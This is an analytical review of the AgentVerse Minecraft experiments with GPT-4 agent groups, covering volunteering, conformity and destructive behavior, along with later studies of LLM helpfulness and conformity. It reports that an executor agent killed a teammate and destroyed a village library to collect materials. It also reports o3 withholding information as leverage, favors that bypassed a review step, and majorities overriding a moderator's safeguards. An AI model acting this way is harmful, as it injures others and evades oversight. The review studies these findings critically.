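# Volunteering, conformity and destructive behavior in AgentVerse groups of language model agents

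## How the Minecraft groups worked and what was recorded

AgentVerse is a software framework in which several AI agents discuss a task, divide it among themselves and carry it out. Each agent is a large language model with a role, a memory of the conversation and some way to act. In 2023 its developers put groups of these agents into Minecraft, a video game in which players collect raw materials and craft objects from them, and reported three behaviors that they had not deliberately programmed. Agents volunteered time, materials and help to one another. Agents that strayed from the group's task returned to it after the others criticized them. Occasionally, an agent killed a teammate or broke apart a village library to collect the materials that dropped.

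AgentVerse calls these volunteer behavior, conformity behavior and destructive behavior, and describes all three as "emergent" without defining the word. The paper uses it for things the group did that nobody wrote into the software, which leaves open whether the agents were instructed to do them.

All of the original evidence comes from one paper, *AgentVerse* by Chen, Su and colleagues (2024), who worked at Tsinghua University, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the technology company Tencent. They posted a first version, labeled "Work in Progress", on the preprint server arXiv on 21 August 2023. The finished paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. The two versions describe the Minecraft groups in much the same way, with a few informative differences.

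### The four stages

A group works in rounds, and each round starts with recruitment. One model, the recruiter, reads the goal and writes a short description of each expert the job seems to need. Each description goes into the prompt of one agent. When asked for advice on building a hydrogen storage station in Ohio, the recruiter described a chemical engineer, a civil engineer and an environmental scientist.

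The agents then talk in one of two structures. In a vertical structure, one agent, the solver, proposes a solution and revises it until the other agents, who review it, agree or the solver reaches the revision limit. Chen and colleagues prefer this structure for problems that need a single answer, such as a sum or a program. In a horizontal structure, the agents speak in turn as equals, each with its own plan, and a further step merges the plans.

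Agents then carry out the merged decision by running code, searching the web or moving a character in a game. Finally, an evaluator, either a person or another model, compares the result with the goal and writes feedback. If the group hasn't met the goal, the recruiter gets the feedback and may change the team. In the Ohio case, an economist and a lawyer replaced two of the three experts for the second round.

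AgentVerse describes this loop in the notation of a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of acting step by step. For a goal $g$, the recruiter $M_r$ produces a group $\mathcal{M} = M_r(g)$. Each agent $m_i$ proposes a decision $a_{m_i}$, and in the horizontal structure a function $f$ merges these into the group's decision, $A = f(\{a_{m_i}\}_i)$. Carrying out $A$ changes the environment's state from $s_{old}$ to $s_{new} = \mathcal{T}(s_{old}, A)$, and the evaluator returns $r = \mathcal{R}(s_{new}, g)$.

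Here $r$ is a piece of text that goes into the next round's prompts, although it usually stands for a number that a learning algorithm tries to maximize. No model's weights change at any point. The groups' behavior in Minecraft came from the prompts, the stored code, the text that passed between the models, and the models themselves, which other people had already trained.

### What changed for Minecraft

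The researchers dropped the recruiter for Minecraft. They reasoned that real players tend to keep the same teammates over many rounds, so they fixed the group by hand and gave every agent the same role, "an experienced Minecraft player". Alice, Bob and Charlie, the agents who appear throughout the transcripts, therefore have no specialties. They differ in name, speaking order and what their characters have picked up so far.

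The agents hold a horizontal discussion, speaking in a preset order until one of them judges that the group agrees on who does what and ends its message with the word END in brackets. An auxiliary agent then reads the whole conversation and works out each character's assignment.

That assignment goes to Voyager, a separate Minecraft agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues published in 2023. Voyager splits an assignment into sub-tasks and solves each one by writing code that moves the character, reusing earlier code where it can. In an example from Chen and colleagues, Voyager might split the assignment to kill three cows into six steps: punch two trees, craft four planks, craft a stick, craft a crafting table, craft a wooden sword, and then kill the cows.

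Each character had its own Voyager agent as executor, and all the executors shared one game world. They started with ready-made code from the Voyager project's public repository and ran on GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4, for consistency with the original Voyager work. The discussion agents ran on GPT-4-0613, the June snapshot, which Chen and colleagues give as the default for all their case studies in the first version of their paper.

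The Alice who speaks in a transcript and the Alice who acts in the game are separate agents running on different snapshots of GPT-4. They share only a name and whatever the auxiliary agent's summary of the discussion passes to the executor. A promise made in the discussion can affect the executor only if the summary includes it. The paper includes none of the Minecraft summaries, so a reader can't tell how much of a plan reached the executor beyond the job itself. For example, an executor could have received "Gather three leather" or "gather three leather, Bob is coming to help."

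The discussion agents get just as little information back. In other tasks an evaluator writes comments on the result, but in Minecraft the feedback consists only of each agent's inventory and its completed or failed sub-tasks. The discussion agents can learn that a character now holds a piece of wool and four sticks, but not how it got them, unless the name of a sub-task reveals it.

According to the appendix, execution stops once an agent accomplishes its own task or all agents have used up five attempts. Read literally, this rule means the first agent to finish ends the round for everyone. The feedback then shows the other agents' tasks as unfinished, whether they were failing or merely slower, and at least one agent enters the next discussion with nothing left to do. Offering to help is a natural next step for that agent, and the rule repeatedly creates this situation.

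The researchers set the $\mathcal{M}$ term in the equations by hand. $f$ is the auxiliary agent's reading of the transcript, $\mathcal{T}$ is the executors and the game, and $\mathcal{R}$ is little more than an inventory list.

### One run: a bookshelf in five rounds

The appendix follows one run from start to finish. Three agents had to craft a bookshelf, which takes six wooden planks and three books. The books take three pieces of leather and nine sheets of paper, and the paper takes nine sugar canes. The authors break the job into nine steps:

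1. Collect nine sugar canes.
2. Craft nine sheets of paper.
3. Kill at least three cows.
4. Collect three pieces of leather.
5. Craft three books.
6. Punch six trees.
7. Collect six logs.
8. Craft six planks.
9. Craft the bookshelf.

In round 0, the first round, Alice listed the ingredients and proposed one agent per raw material. Bob took on the planks and suggested Charlie for the leather. Charlie accepted, which left Alice with the sugar canes. When the round ended, only Bob had delivered his material, and progress was 33%, according to the appendix.

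Bob began round 1 by reporting the planks and telling the other two to try again. Alice then asked Bob to join her in looking for sugar canes, and Bob agreed. That brought progress to 44%. In round 2, Alice and Bob offered to help Charlie with the leather. In round 3, Charlie admitted to having drifted into crafting other things, and progress was 66% after that round. In round 4, the agents pooled their materials and finished the shelf.

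Chen and colleagues do not explain how they computed the percentages, but a plain count of the nine steps reproduces them. The steps are trees, logs, planks, sugar canes, cows, leather, paper, books and the bookshelf.

The agents collected more materials than they needed, which a count of steps does not capture. According to Bob's stocktaking in round 4, Alice and Bob each held eleven sugar canes, though the group needed only nine in total, and the three agents together had six pieces of leather, though they needed only three. Alice had enough leather and sugar cane for all the books and lacked only Bob's planks, but the group still agreed that Bob and Charlie should hand over their leather too. The agents did coordinate, in that they agreed on a plan and it worked, but this run cannot show whether the three of them finished sooner than a single Voyager would have.

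In round 4 of the transcript, at least two messages seem to carry the wrong speaker's name. A request for leather addressed to "Charlie and Bob" appears under Bob's name, and a promise to give Alice leather appears under Alice's. The first version of the paper contains a similar error. Chen and colleagues describe Bob stepping in when Alice struggles to kill three cows, but in the transcript the cows are Charlie's job and Bob first helps Alice with sugar canes. The conference version omits that passage. These small errors do not change the overall account, but they suggest that nobody went through the transcripts systematically.

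### What the authors recorded

For the three behaviors the record is a single figure with six excerpts.

| Authors' label | What the group was making | What the excerpt holds |
|---|---|---|
| Time contribution (volunteer) | Two sheets of paper | Two messages |
| Resource contribution (volunteer) | Two sheets of paper | Two messages |
| Assistance contribution (volunteer) | A bookshelf, round 2 | Three messages |
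| Conformity | A bookshelf, round 3 | Three messages |
| Agent destruction | A painting | Two messages and one line on what Alice's executor did |
| Environment destruction | Three books | Two messages and one line on what Bob's executor did |

In total, there are fourteen messages, several of them abridged, and two one-line descriptions. The excerpts about the help with the leather and Charlie's return to the task come from consecutive rounds of the bookshelf run. The six excerpts therefore come from at most five runs, and fewer if the two about paper are from the same run.

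For volunteering and conformity, the figure prints excerpts of what discussion agents said to each other. The destructive cases mainly concern what an executor did, and the paper summarizes those actions without printing any code, game log or list of sub-tasks. Readers can therefore check the wording of an offer of help but not the account of the killing.

Chen and colleagues write that they identified the behaviors "by examining the decision-making process". They do not report how many runs they examined, how often each behavior occurred, or any coding procedure. A coding procedure would state a rule for distinguishing volunteering from ordinary division of labor in the messages, have several readers apply it, and check how well they agreed.

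The paper also reports no Minecraft runs with a lone Voyager or with a group of Voyagers that skipped the discussion. It does compare groups with single agents elsewhere, for instance on ten tool-use tasks, of which the group completed nine and a single agent three. Running a lone Voyager in Minecraft would have shown whether an executor breaks up libraries without a group, and running a group without discussion would have shown whether talking changed what the characters did.

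The first version contains a partial explanation. Chen and colleagues write that the efficiency of groups is hard to measure because chance plays a large part in Minecraft. For example, one agent may find cows quickly while a whole group finds none. They are right about the role of chance, but the way to deal with it is to play many games and report the totals. Chance also makes a handful of selected excerpts harder to interpret.

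The AgentVerse paper also claims that the behaviors occur outside Minecraft. Its first version says they emerged in "most" of the case studies, which covered software development and consulting as well as Minecraft. The conference version says only that the behaviors need not be confined to Minecraft and also appear in experiments such as tool use. Neither version labels any example from outside the game as one of these behaviors.

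The appendix prints prompts for five other tasks but not the one for Minecraft, so readers can't tell whether the agents offered help unasked. The most similar printed prompt is the discussion prompt for tool use, which has the same horizontal structure and closing marker. It tells the agents to coordinate "in a highly efficient manner". If the Minecraft prompt shares that wording, the agents were following instructions when they did some of their volunteering.

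The actual text is most likely in the project's code. A copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, has an entry dated 5 October 2023 that lists the Minecraft example under the "minecraft" branch of the OpenBMB/AgentVerse repository.

On frequency, the authors offer one word: an agent "occasionally" resorts to harming others or wrecking the library. No rate follows from it, and a short calculation shows how wide the possibilities are. Suppose an event turned up once in $n$ independent runs, each with the same chance $p$. The exact 95% interval for $p$ starts at the value where seeing at least one event would have a probability of only 2.5%, which is $1 - 0.975^{1/n}$. It ends at the value where seeing at most one event would have a probability of only 2.5%, the solution of

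$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.025.$$

The interval is about 0.3% to 45% for one event in 10 runs, and about 0.03% to 5% for one event in 100 runs. Depending on the reading, "occasional" could therefore mean a killing in almost every second game or in one game out of several thousand. Even these intervals are too generous, because the calculation assumes that somebody checked every run and counted. Excerpts that authors pick because they are striking show that something can happen, but give very little evidence of how often.

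Peer review did not fill these gaps. The version accepted at ICLR is mainly about the framework and its performance, and it has no more counts for the Minecraft behaviors than the preprint had. No one appears to have published an independent replication of the three behaviors in the original setup. A faithful replication would need both GPT-4 snapshots from 2023, the same stock of Voyager code and the unprinted prompt. Using newer models in the same roles would make it a study of those models.

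## Volunteering: offers of time, materials and help

Chen and colleagues define "volunteer behavior" as actions that an agent intends to benefit others. They distinguish three kinds, in which the agent offers its time, its materials, or its help with a teammate's job.

### What the agents offered

The offer of time comes from a game in which Alice and Bob had to craft two sheets of paper, which required three sugar canes. Alice suggested that one of them gather the cane while the other got ready to craft. Bob replied, "To be more efficient, how about we both gather sugar canes?" According to Chen and colleagues, Alice had meant to gather the cane herself, and Bob offered time he would otherwise have spent idle. But in the printed message, Alice wrote only "one of us". She could just as well have meant Bob, in which case his proposal was a request for help.

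The offer of materials also concerns two sheets of paper. Alice had gathered all the cane, and Bob had the crafting table, the block players use to make most objects. Alice offered to drop her cane so that Bob could pick it up and craft the paper, and Bob agreed to meet at the table. In Minecraft any player can use a crafting table once somebody has placed it, so Alice could have crafted the paper herself, and the exchange settled which of them would do this last step.

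The offer of help comes from round 2 of the bookshelf run. Alice and Bob had the planks and the sugar cane, but Charlie had no leather yet. Alice said Charlie was still struggling and asked Bob whether they should help. Bob agreed, and Charlie accepted. This is the most convincing of the three excerpts because Alice and Bob had finished their own jobs before offering to help with Charlie's.

Their help seems to have been somewhat useful. After that round the group had one piece of leather, which Bob had collected. By round 4 Alice had three pieces, Charlie two and Bob one, so Charlie alone would have been one short of three. But the paper's drawing of the run shows each agent assigned three pieces in round 3, and a round may end as soon as one agent completes its assignment. Alice's third piece may have ended the round just before Charlie found another.

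### Helping without obligation

For the idea of volunteering, Chen and colleagues cite research on people, including a 1995 study of AIDS volunteers by Allen Omoto and Mark Snyder. Its title describes volunteering as "sustained helping without obligation". This requires more than benefiting others, since a nurse on shift benefits patients without volunteering. We call people volunteers when nobody makes them help and they give something up to do it, such as a free evening. One offer in a short game is hardly "sustained", but the other conditions matter more.

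The agents' offers benefited the whole group, including the agents who made them. Alice and Bob could not finish the bookshelf without leather, so helping Charlie also advanced their own task. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) sorts each move in a social dilemma by its effects on the agent's own payoff and on the whole system's, and it separates altruism that doesn't lower the agent's payoff from altruism that does. This sorting requires two payoffs that can differ, but the Minecraft agents had one goal and no private scores, so a move that helped the group also helped the agent who made it.

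The Minecraft prompt may have required the agents to make these offers, but the AgentVerse paper does not print it. The paper does print the tool-use prompt, which demands efficiency and leaves little room for volunteering. Under that prompt, agents should work in parallel, each taking on a sub-task, and the sub-tasks may be identical "for faster task accomplishment". An agent that dislikes a teammate's division of the work may propose a better one. An agent that followed these instructions in the paper-making game would, like Bob, turn down a plan that left one of them waiting and suggest that both gather cane.

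The Minecraft prompt may or may not contain the same instructions. The tool-use prompt calls the other agents "other players", which fits a game better than a web search. This is a small clue that the researchers may have adapted one prompt from the other. If the Minecraft prompt does contain the same instructions, Bob's offer shows that GPT-4 could follow an instruction to use everyone's time, which is useful but different from helping unasked.

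The agents also gave up very little by making these offers. Chen and colleagues describe the time as "unallocated", meaning that the agent had no other use for it. Alice needed the sugar cane only to make the group's paper, and she and Bob turned to the leather after finishing their own assignments. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which helping takes time from an agent's own work. A coding agent with a fixed deadline shares a forum with a second agent, which keeps failing at a difficult proof. The two have no common task or operator. An unprompted offer of help there would be much closer to what people mean by volunteering.

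Psychologists who study teams use the term "backing up" for helping with a teammate's part of the job when the teammate is falling short. This is a better name for what Alice and Bob did because it fits a group with a common goal and doesn't suggest sacrifice. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2003 paper on this behavior by Christopher Porter and colleagues.

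### How much time the offers saved

Bob gave efficiency as his reason, and a small calculation shows that efficiency is enough to explain the offer. Suppose an agent needs time $t$ to gather one cane. If $k$ agents share out $n$ canes, they need

$$\left\lceil \frac{n}{k} \right\rceil t,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up, since nobody gathers half a cane. For three canes, one agent needs $3t$ and two agents need $2t$. Bob's plan cuts the gathering time by a third. An agent that cared only about finishing the paper, and not at all about Alice, would have proposed the same thing.

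The time saving depends on the agents dividing the canes between them, which they apparently didn't do in the bookshelf run. The drawing of that run shows Alice and Bob each assigned nine canes in round 1, which would explain why the group ended up with more than twice what it needed. If every cane takes exactly $t$ to gather, two agents that each gather the full number finish no sooner than one agent working alone.

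Two agents that each look for all three canes can still save time, because the group can move on once the quicker one finishes. Suppose the time to find a cane is exponentially distributed with mean $t$, and the agents search independently. One agent then needs $3t$ on average to find three canes, while the quicker of two needs about $2.06t$. Two agents that pooled their finds would need only $1.5t$. So the duplicated work in the bookshelf run may have helped, but much less than dividing the work would have.

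Chen and colleagues write that the volunteer behaviors sped up the group's work, but they did not measure this. They report no times for the Minecraft groups and no comparison with groups that kept to their original assignments. The claim is plausible for the paper-making task but doubtful for the bookshelf task, where the helpers gathered a lot of material nobody needed.

*Collaborating Action by Action* (2025) later introduced MineCollab, a set of crafting, cooking and construction tasks for several agents in Minecraft. The leading agents of the time struggled both to reason about the game world and to communicate, so agreeable discussion did not guarantee good joint work. TickingCollabBench, a test from *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (2026), gives agents different abilities and requires them to coordinate within real-time limits. In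 the AgentVerse group, by contrast, Alice, Bob and Charlie had identical roles, and any of them could in principle have made the bookshelf alone.

Chen and colleagues claim only to have observed "similar behaviors" to human volunteering. For engineering purposes, the agents' motive doesn't matter much, because somebody who builds a group of agents wants idle ones to find useful work regardless. But the name can mislead readers who use it to predict behavior. People who think of these agents as volunteers will expect them to help even when busy, or when the agent in trouble belongs to somebody else, and the three excerpts contain no evidence about either case.

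### Later experiments on helping

Even when agents lose nothing by helping, how much they help depends heavily on the model. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model into a 20-round game. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information that other agents might hold. Agents could send a piece without penalty and keep a copy. The researchers told every agent to cooperate and maximize the system's total revenue, but each agent earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted.

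A simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks. The researchers ran eight language models from 2025 five times each and compared their results with this ceiling. Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 79% of it, Claude Sonnet 4 65%, o3-mini 50%, o3 17% and GPT-4.1-mini 6%. General ability did not predict the result, since o3 did worse than o3-mini despite being the stronger model.

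Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out whether the weaker groups were unable or unwilling to cooperate. When software answered all requests, o3 reached 95% of the ceiling, so it could ask for information and submit tasks. When software made all the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached 15%.

The second half of this test is harder to interpret than the first. In the ordinary game o3-mini answered 95% of requests, yet its output fell from 50% of the ceiling to 17% once the software issued every possible request. Some agents may have been willing to share but handled the large number of requests badly. There is stronger evidence that o3 was unwilling. It answered only 60% of requests in the ordinary game, and 39% of its private notes contained plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece shared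 raised its output by 191%.

These results partly support the AgentVerse observation. Some models withheld help that they could have given at no loss to themselves, even when explicitly told to cooperate, so a cooperative prompt would not have guaranteed the offers in Minecraft. GPT-4's readiness to help came at least partly from the model itself. The comparison is inexact because the agents in the newer experiment earned separate revenues, unlike the Minecraft agents.

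In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) removed both the common goal and the instruction. Their agents worked on separate tasks in a shared workspace, with no joint reward, and sometimes one agent needed a change that another could make. The researchers counted a favor only when the helper completed the change, not when it offered or promised to. This rule is stricter than the one used for the Minecraft excerpts, which show only offers.

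They also recorded how each favor came about, including whether the recipient had asked for it. In the bookshelf run, Bob helped with the sugar cane in round 1 after Alice asked him directly, but nobody in the printed exchange asked Alice and Bob to help with the leather.

Agents often helped one another without a common goal or an instruction to do so. Across four models, they did favors in 58.8% of runs on the main benchmark and in 95% on a second benchmark that uses realistic code repositories.

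Alice and Bob shared a goal and may also have had an instruction, so their offers are weaker evidence of willingness to help. Choudhury and colleagues also found that helpfulness has risks, since the favors bypassed a review step and some harmed a team outside the exchange.

Economists measure helping more directly with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money with another, who has no say. A purely self-interested player would give nothing, so researchers commonly use the size of the gift to measure altruism, as *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with human results in this and other games. None matched human giving in the dictator game. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting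 whatever the other does, people cooperate between 20% and 50% of the time across studies. Every model either cooperated far more often than that or never cooperated.

A model that gives often may not be responding to anyone's need. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used a game in which players pay into a common fund to avoid a shared loss. The researchers paired the models with scripted partners whose behavior made every contribution a waste of money, so the best response was to pay nothing. No model did so, and two models kept paying after the outcome was settled.

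That looks more like a fixed habit of cooperating than a judgment about when help would be useful. Alice's offer to Charlie could have come from the same habit. She did mention Charlie's trouble with the leather, but the feedback had just listed the unfinished task, and an agent that offered help out of habit would probably have mentioned it too. A test could give Alice an urgent job of her own, or a Charlie who was doing fine, to see whether she still offered to help.

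## Conformity: returning to the task and yielding to the group

In research on human groups, conformity means adjusting one's behavior to fit a group's norms or goals. Chen and colleagues borrow the term and illustrate it with one exchange of three messages from the bookshelf run.

### Charlie and the leather

By round 3 the group had one piece of leather and needed two more. Alice told Charlie that he had been "very busy crafting" but that the group needed leather. Bob agreed with her plan and asked whether Charlie accepted it. Charlie said he had got "sidetracked with other tasks" and would go back to gathering leather.

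Charlie had already agreed one round earlier, when the other two offered to help, that all three should gather leather, so he did not have to change his mind to write this. Alice was also right that the group was still short. Charlie's executor, a separate agent from the Charlie who apologized, had done the crafting.

The apology may not have affected the game. The agents had settled on leather in round 2 and again in round 3, so the auxiliary agent would probably have given Charlie's executor the same job even if Charlie had ignored the criticism. Charlie had two pieces by round 4, but that may be because his executor found cows this time.

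Charlie's crafting may have been part of the task, since Voyager may craft a wooden sword before it hunts cows. Chen and colleagues write that Charlie's items did not contribute "directly" to the task, but that would also be true of a sword. The excerpt doesn't identify the items. If they were preparations for the hunt, Charlie accepted an unfair complaint from Alice.

### Three meanings of conformity

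Conformity can mean accepting a correction because it is right, keeping to a plan because one agreed to it, or giving up a correct judgment because everybody else disagrees. The psychologist Solomon Asch made the last kind famous in the 1950s.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) describes Asch's experiment. Asch put one real participant in a room with seven to nine people who were secretly working for him. Everyone had to say aloud which of three lines matched a target line. On certain trials the helpers, who answered first, all named the same wrong line. Participants went along with them on about 32% of those trials, but on only about 5.5% when a single helper gave the right answer. The right answer was easy to see, so Asch could attribute the errors to the group.

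In the AgentVerse paper's account, Charlie accepted a valid correction and returned to a plan he had agreed to. To test for conformity in Asch's sense, Alice and Bob would have had to press him to do something wrong, such as to stop looking for leather while the group was still short of it. The difference matters in practice because an agent that returns to its task when criticized is useful, while one that drops a right answer when criticized is a liability. Either agent would have written Charlie's reply, so the reply doesn't show which kind he is.

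This kind of correction can also happen without pressure from teammates. In a tool-use example from the same paper, one agent left out part of the user's request, the evaluator pointed this out, and the agents supplied the missing part in the next round.

### Wrong feedback on math problems

The paper's results on MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems, are better evidence of conformity in Asch's sense, although Chen and colleagues don't use the word there. GPT-3.5 solved 82.4% of the problems when one agent worked alone within AgentVerse, but 80.8% when agents worked as a group. Chen and colleagues found that an agent with a correct answer sometimes changed it after another agent wrongly criticized it. They attribute roughly 10% of the errors to this and report that it did not happen with GPT-4.

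The English part of MGSM has only 250 problems. GPT-3.5 got 206 of them right alone and 202 in a group. Ten percent of the group's 48 errors is about five problems, enough to account for the entire four-problem gap.

The evidence that GPT-4 was immune is much weaker. GPT-4 groups scored 95.2%, which leaves 12 errors. If wrong feedback had caused 10% of GPT-4's errors too, the chance of finding no such case among 12 would be $0.9^{12}$, or about 28%. GPT-4 scored slightly higher alone, at 96.0%, but the difference is only two problems.

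There is a further difficulty. The number of errors caused by wrong feedback is roughly

$$E = N \cdot a \cdot w \cdot c,$$

where $N$ is the number of problems, $a$ the share that the solver first gets right, $w$ the chance that a reviewer then objects wrongly, and $c$ the chance that the solver gives in. Only $c$ measures conformity. GPT-4 makes fewer mistakes on these problems, so its reviewers presumably raised fewer wrong objections, and $E$ could have been zero because $w$ was tiny. Chen and colleagues don't report how often a GPT-4 solver received wrong criticism and stood firm.

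The wording of the prompt may also have raised $c$. The prompt contained the solver's earlier answer, the criticism, and an instruction to use this information to provide the correct solution, but no statement that the criticism might be mistaken.

The researchers limited the group to two agents for math because they had noticed that additional reviewers made wrong criticism more likely. In a separate comparison of group sizes, they ran each setting three times, and the table gives the average percentage of correct answers and the standard deviation. The scores are close to GPT-3.5's elsewhere in the paper.

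| Setting | Math | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no framework | 81.2 ± 0.6 | 72.3 ± 0.3 |
| One agent in AgentVerse | 83.2 ± 1.5 | 73.4 ± 1.9 |
| Two agents | 82.3 ± 0.2 | 74.8 ± 0.7 |
| Three agents | 82.8 ± 0.0 | 74.6 ± 1.1 |
| Four agents | 81.6 ± 1.3 | 74.8 ± 0.6 |

Four agents scored 1.6 points lower in math than one agent in the framework. The standard error of that difference is about 1.1 points, so it could easily be chance. The two-agent average was 82.3, well above the 80.8 in the main comparison, which also used two agents. With a standard deviation of only 0.2, repeated runs should not differ by that much, and the paper does not explain the gap. It is therefore uncertain whether discussion harms math performance, even though some agents in the transcripts gave up right answers.

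In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues compared the two discussion structures on the same math problems. A single agent scored 79.6%, a vertical group 81.2% and a horizontal group 77.2%. They attribute the low horizontal score to the agents speaking in turn. When one agent proposed a flawed solution or challenged a correct one, later speakers often followed the mistake. In the vertical structure, where the reviewers comment simultaneously, good comments from the majority often outweighed a bad one.

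The Minecraft groups used the horizontal structure, and Charlie spoke after Alice and Bob had agreed. The math agents tended to go wrong in this position. But the two structures differ by only ten problems, and the reported single-agent score is for GPT-3.5, so the comparison is weak evidence about GPT-4 agents planning a bookshelf.

### Experiments with scripted peers

Later researchers measured $c$ directly by writing the wrong feedback themselves. Soffer and colleagues first asked a model multiple-choice questions without showing it anyone else's answers, and kept only the questions it answered correctly. They then asked each of these questions again in a fresh conversation, listing the answers of seven other participants, who all chose the same wrong option and gave no reasons. The conformity rate is the share of these questions on which the model switched to that wrong option.

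Twelve open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, did nine tasks that ranged from a text version of Asch's lines to science questions and logic puzzles. On average the models conformed 13.3% of the time. The six models that could solve at least 70% of the questions alone conformed 10.4% of the time, about a third of the 32% Asch found in people. The comparison is loose, since Asch's participants had to contradict a room full of people aloud, while the models read a list of letters.

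Conformity varied widely between models and tasks. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, conformed 40.8% of the time, while no other model exceeded 16.9%. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks it found hardest. Some models hardly ever conformed on a task they could solve reliably but did so more than 60% of the time on one they could not. Asking the models to reason before answering halved the average rate, to 6.7%.

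Unlike Asch's participants, the models were almost unaffected, on average, by a single peer with the right answer (14.1% against 13.3%). Models with up to 14 billion parameters mostly kept the wrong answer until the number of correct peers approached or reached a majority. They seem to have gone by how many peers gave each answer, which fits the finding that a majority of good reviews could rescue a vertical AgentVerse group.

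An earlier experiment, reported in *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), tested whether the format of a group conversation was enough to confuse a model. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell sharply when all the peers gave the same wrong answer. Adding more peers had little effect when their answers differed, so the drop came from the peers' agreement.

### Groups of live agents

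Scripted peers never reply, so these experiments do not test how agents influence one another over several rounds. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had groups of seven agents judge 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated. They varied how many neighbors' judgments each agent could see, from two (in a ring) to all six other agents.

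In every round each agent stated a verdict $y$ (1 for false, 0 for true) and a confidence $p$. A formula then combined the agent's own verdict with those of its neighbors:

$$s_i = \frac{\alpha\, p_i y_i + (1-\alpha)\sum_j p_j y_j}{\alpha\, p_i + (1-\alpha)\sum_j p_j}.$$

If $s_i$ was at least 0.5, the agent's verdict became "false". The setting $\alpha$ controls how much an agent's own verdict counts.

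This formula builds some conformity into the experiment. If $\alpha$ is 0.75 and all agents are equally confident, an agent's own verdict has a weight of 0.75 and each neighbor's has a weight of 0.25. Two neighbors cannot outvote the agent, but five dissenting neighbors out of six can. Groups with more connections agreed faster, partly because the neighbors' combined weight grows with their number.

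The models contributed to it too. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula gives the neighbors no weight, though the agents still read the neighbors' reports. Yet groups of GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, took only 2.9 rounds to agree when every agent could see all the others, compared with 5.0 rounds in the ring. The agents must have been changing their verdicts in response to what they read.

Groups often judged the claims more accurately than a single agent. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, GPT-4o groups were correct on 79% of claims in the ring and 85% when fully connected, compared with 70% for a single agent. GPT-3.5 groups reached 75% and 78%, compared with 64% for a single agent. Han and colleagues report the standard errors only as "below 0.09", which could mean as much as nine percentage points, so the differences between networks may be noise. They also found that GPT-4o groups sometimes agreed on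 a wrong verdict with high confidence, more often when agents had many connections and gave their own verdicts little weight.

Results on math problems are less favorable. In *CONCAT*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied groups solving problems from GSM8K, the source of MGSM's English problems. After agents saw two peers' answers, they went from right to wrong over 15% more often than from wrong to right. Part of this gap is expected, since an agent that is usually right has more correct answers to lose. But an agent that weighed its peers' arguments well would still have gained more correct answers than it lost.

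A majority can also prevail over safeguards meant to restrain it. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026, since retitled *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*), Huang, Jiang and colleagues ran each group simulation several times with the same roles and prompts. In some simulations, agents discussed a question over several rounds with a moderator. The majority tended to win over the group even when an expert minority disagreed and the moderator had initially opposed the majority's view, although nobody had instructed the agents to conform. The researchers report that such failures occur with "non-trivial" frequency and conclude that safeguards on individual agents cannot prevent them.

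### Whether stronger models resist

Chen and colleagues concluded from the math results that agents need to be resilient to conflicting information, and that GPT-4 was. Later work supports the narrower claim that stronger models resist conflicting information better on questions they can answer on their own. In the twelve-model study, a model's size predicted very well how many questions it could solve, but did not significantly predict how often it conformed when it answered without reasoning. With reasoning, larger models did conform less. The earlier *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) also found that conformity depended on the model, the size of the majority and how long the agents had interacted. Soffer and colleagues report that the share of answers that stayed independent in that study rose from 19.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 to 57.6% for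 the 72-billion-parameter version.

GPT-4 solved about 95% of the MGSM problems, so wrong feedback was unlikely to change its answers often. The result does not show whether wrong feedback would change its answers to harder problems.

Newer models still follow the group. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six of the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ten sentences with a missing word. They first asked each model to fill the blank 100 times to find which words it used most often. Then they had it choose from two of those words and two fillers, with and without a report that the other participants had all picked whichever of the two words it had used less often.

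When both words were among the model's own frequent answers, a report that ten participants had chosen the less popular word raised its share by 49 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average increase was 30 points for a word that the model had never produced but that was close in meaning to its favorite, and zero for a word with a very different meaning. A report of five participants was enough to produce most of the effect.

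These sentences have no single correct answer, so a model that switches is not making a mistake. It may reasonably treat the other participants' answers as evidence about which word fits. But much of what the Minecraft groups discussed had no single correct answer either. Several divisions of the work would have produced a bookshelf, and a plan only had to sound plausible for the others to accept it. In round 4, for instance, the agents agreed without objection that Bob and Charlie should hand their leather to Alice, who already had enough. They may have overlooked that she had enough or gone along with the suggestion anyway, but their agreement is a better candidate for conformity in Asch's sense than Charlie's return to the leather.

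## Destructive behavior: killing a teammate and breaking a library

Chen and colleagues describe two cases of destructive behavior. In both, the discussion was friendly, but an executor then caused harm while carrying out its assignment.

### The painting and the books

In one game, Alice and Bob had to craft a painting, which takes one piece of wool and eight sticks. Alice asked Bob to drop one piece of wool and four sticks for her, presumably because she already had the other four. Bob agreed. Chen and colleagues report that Alice's executor then killed Bob and collected the dropped items.

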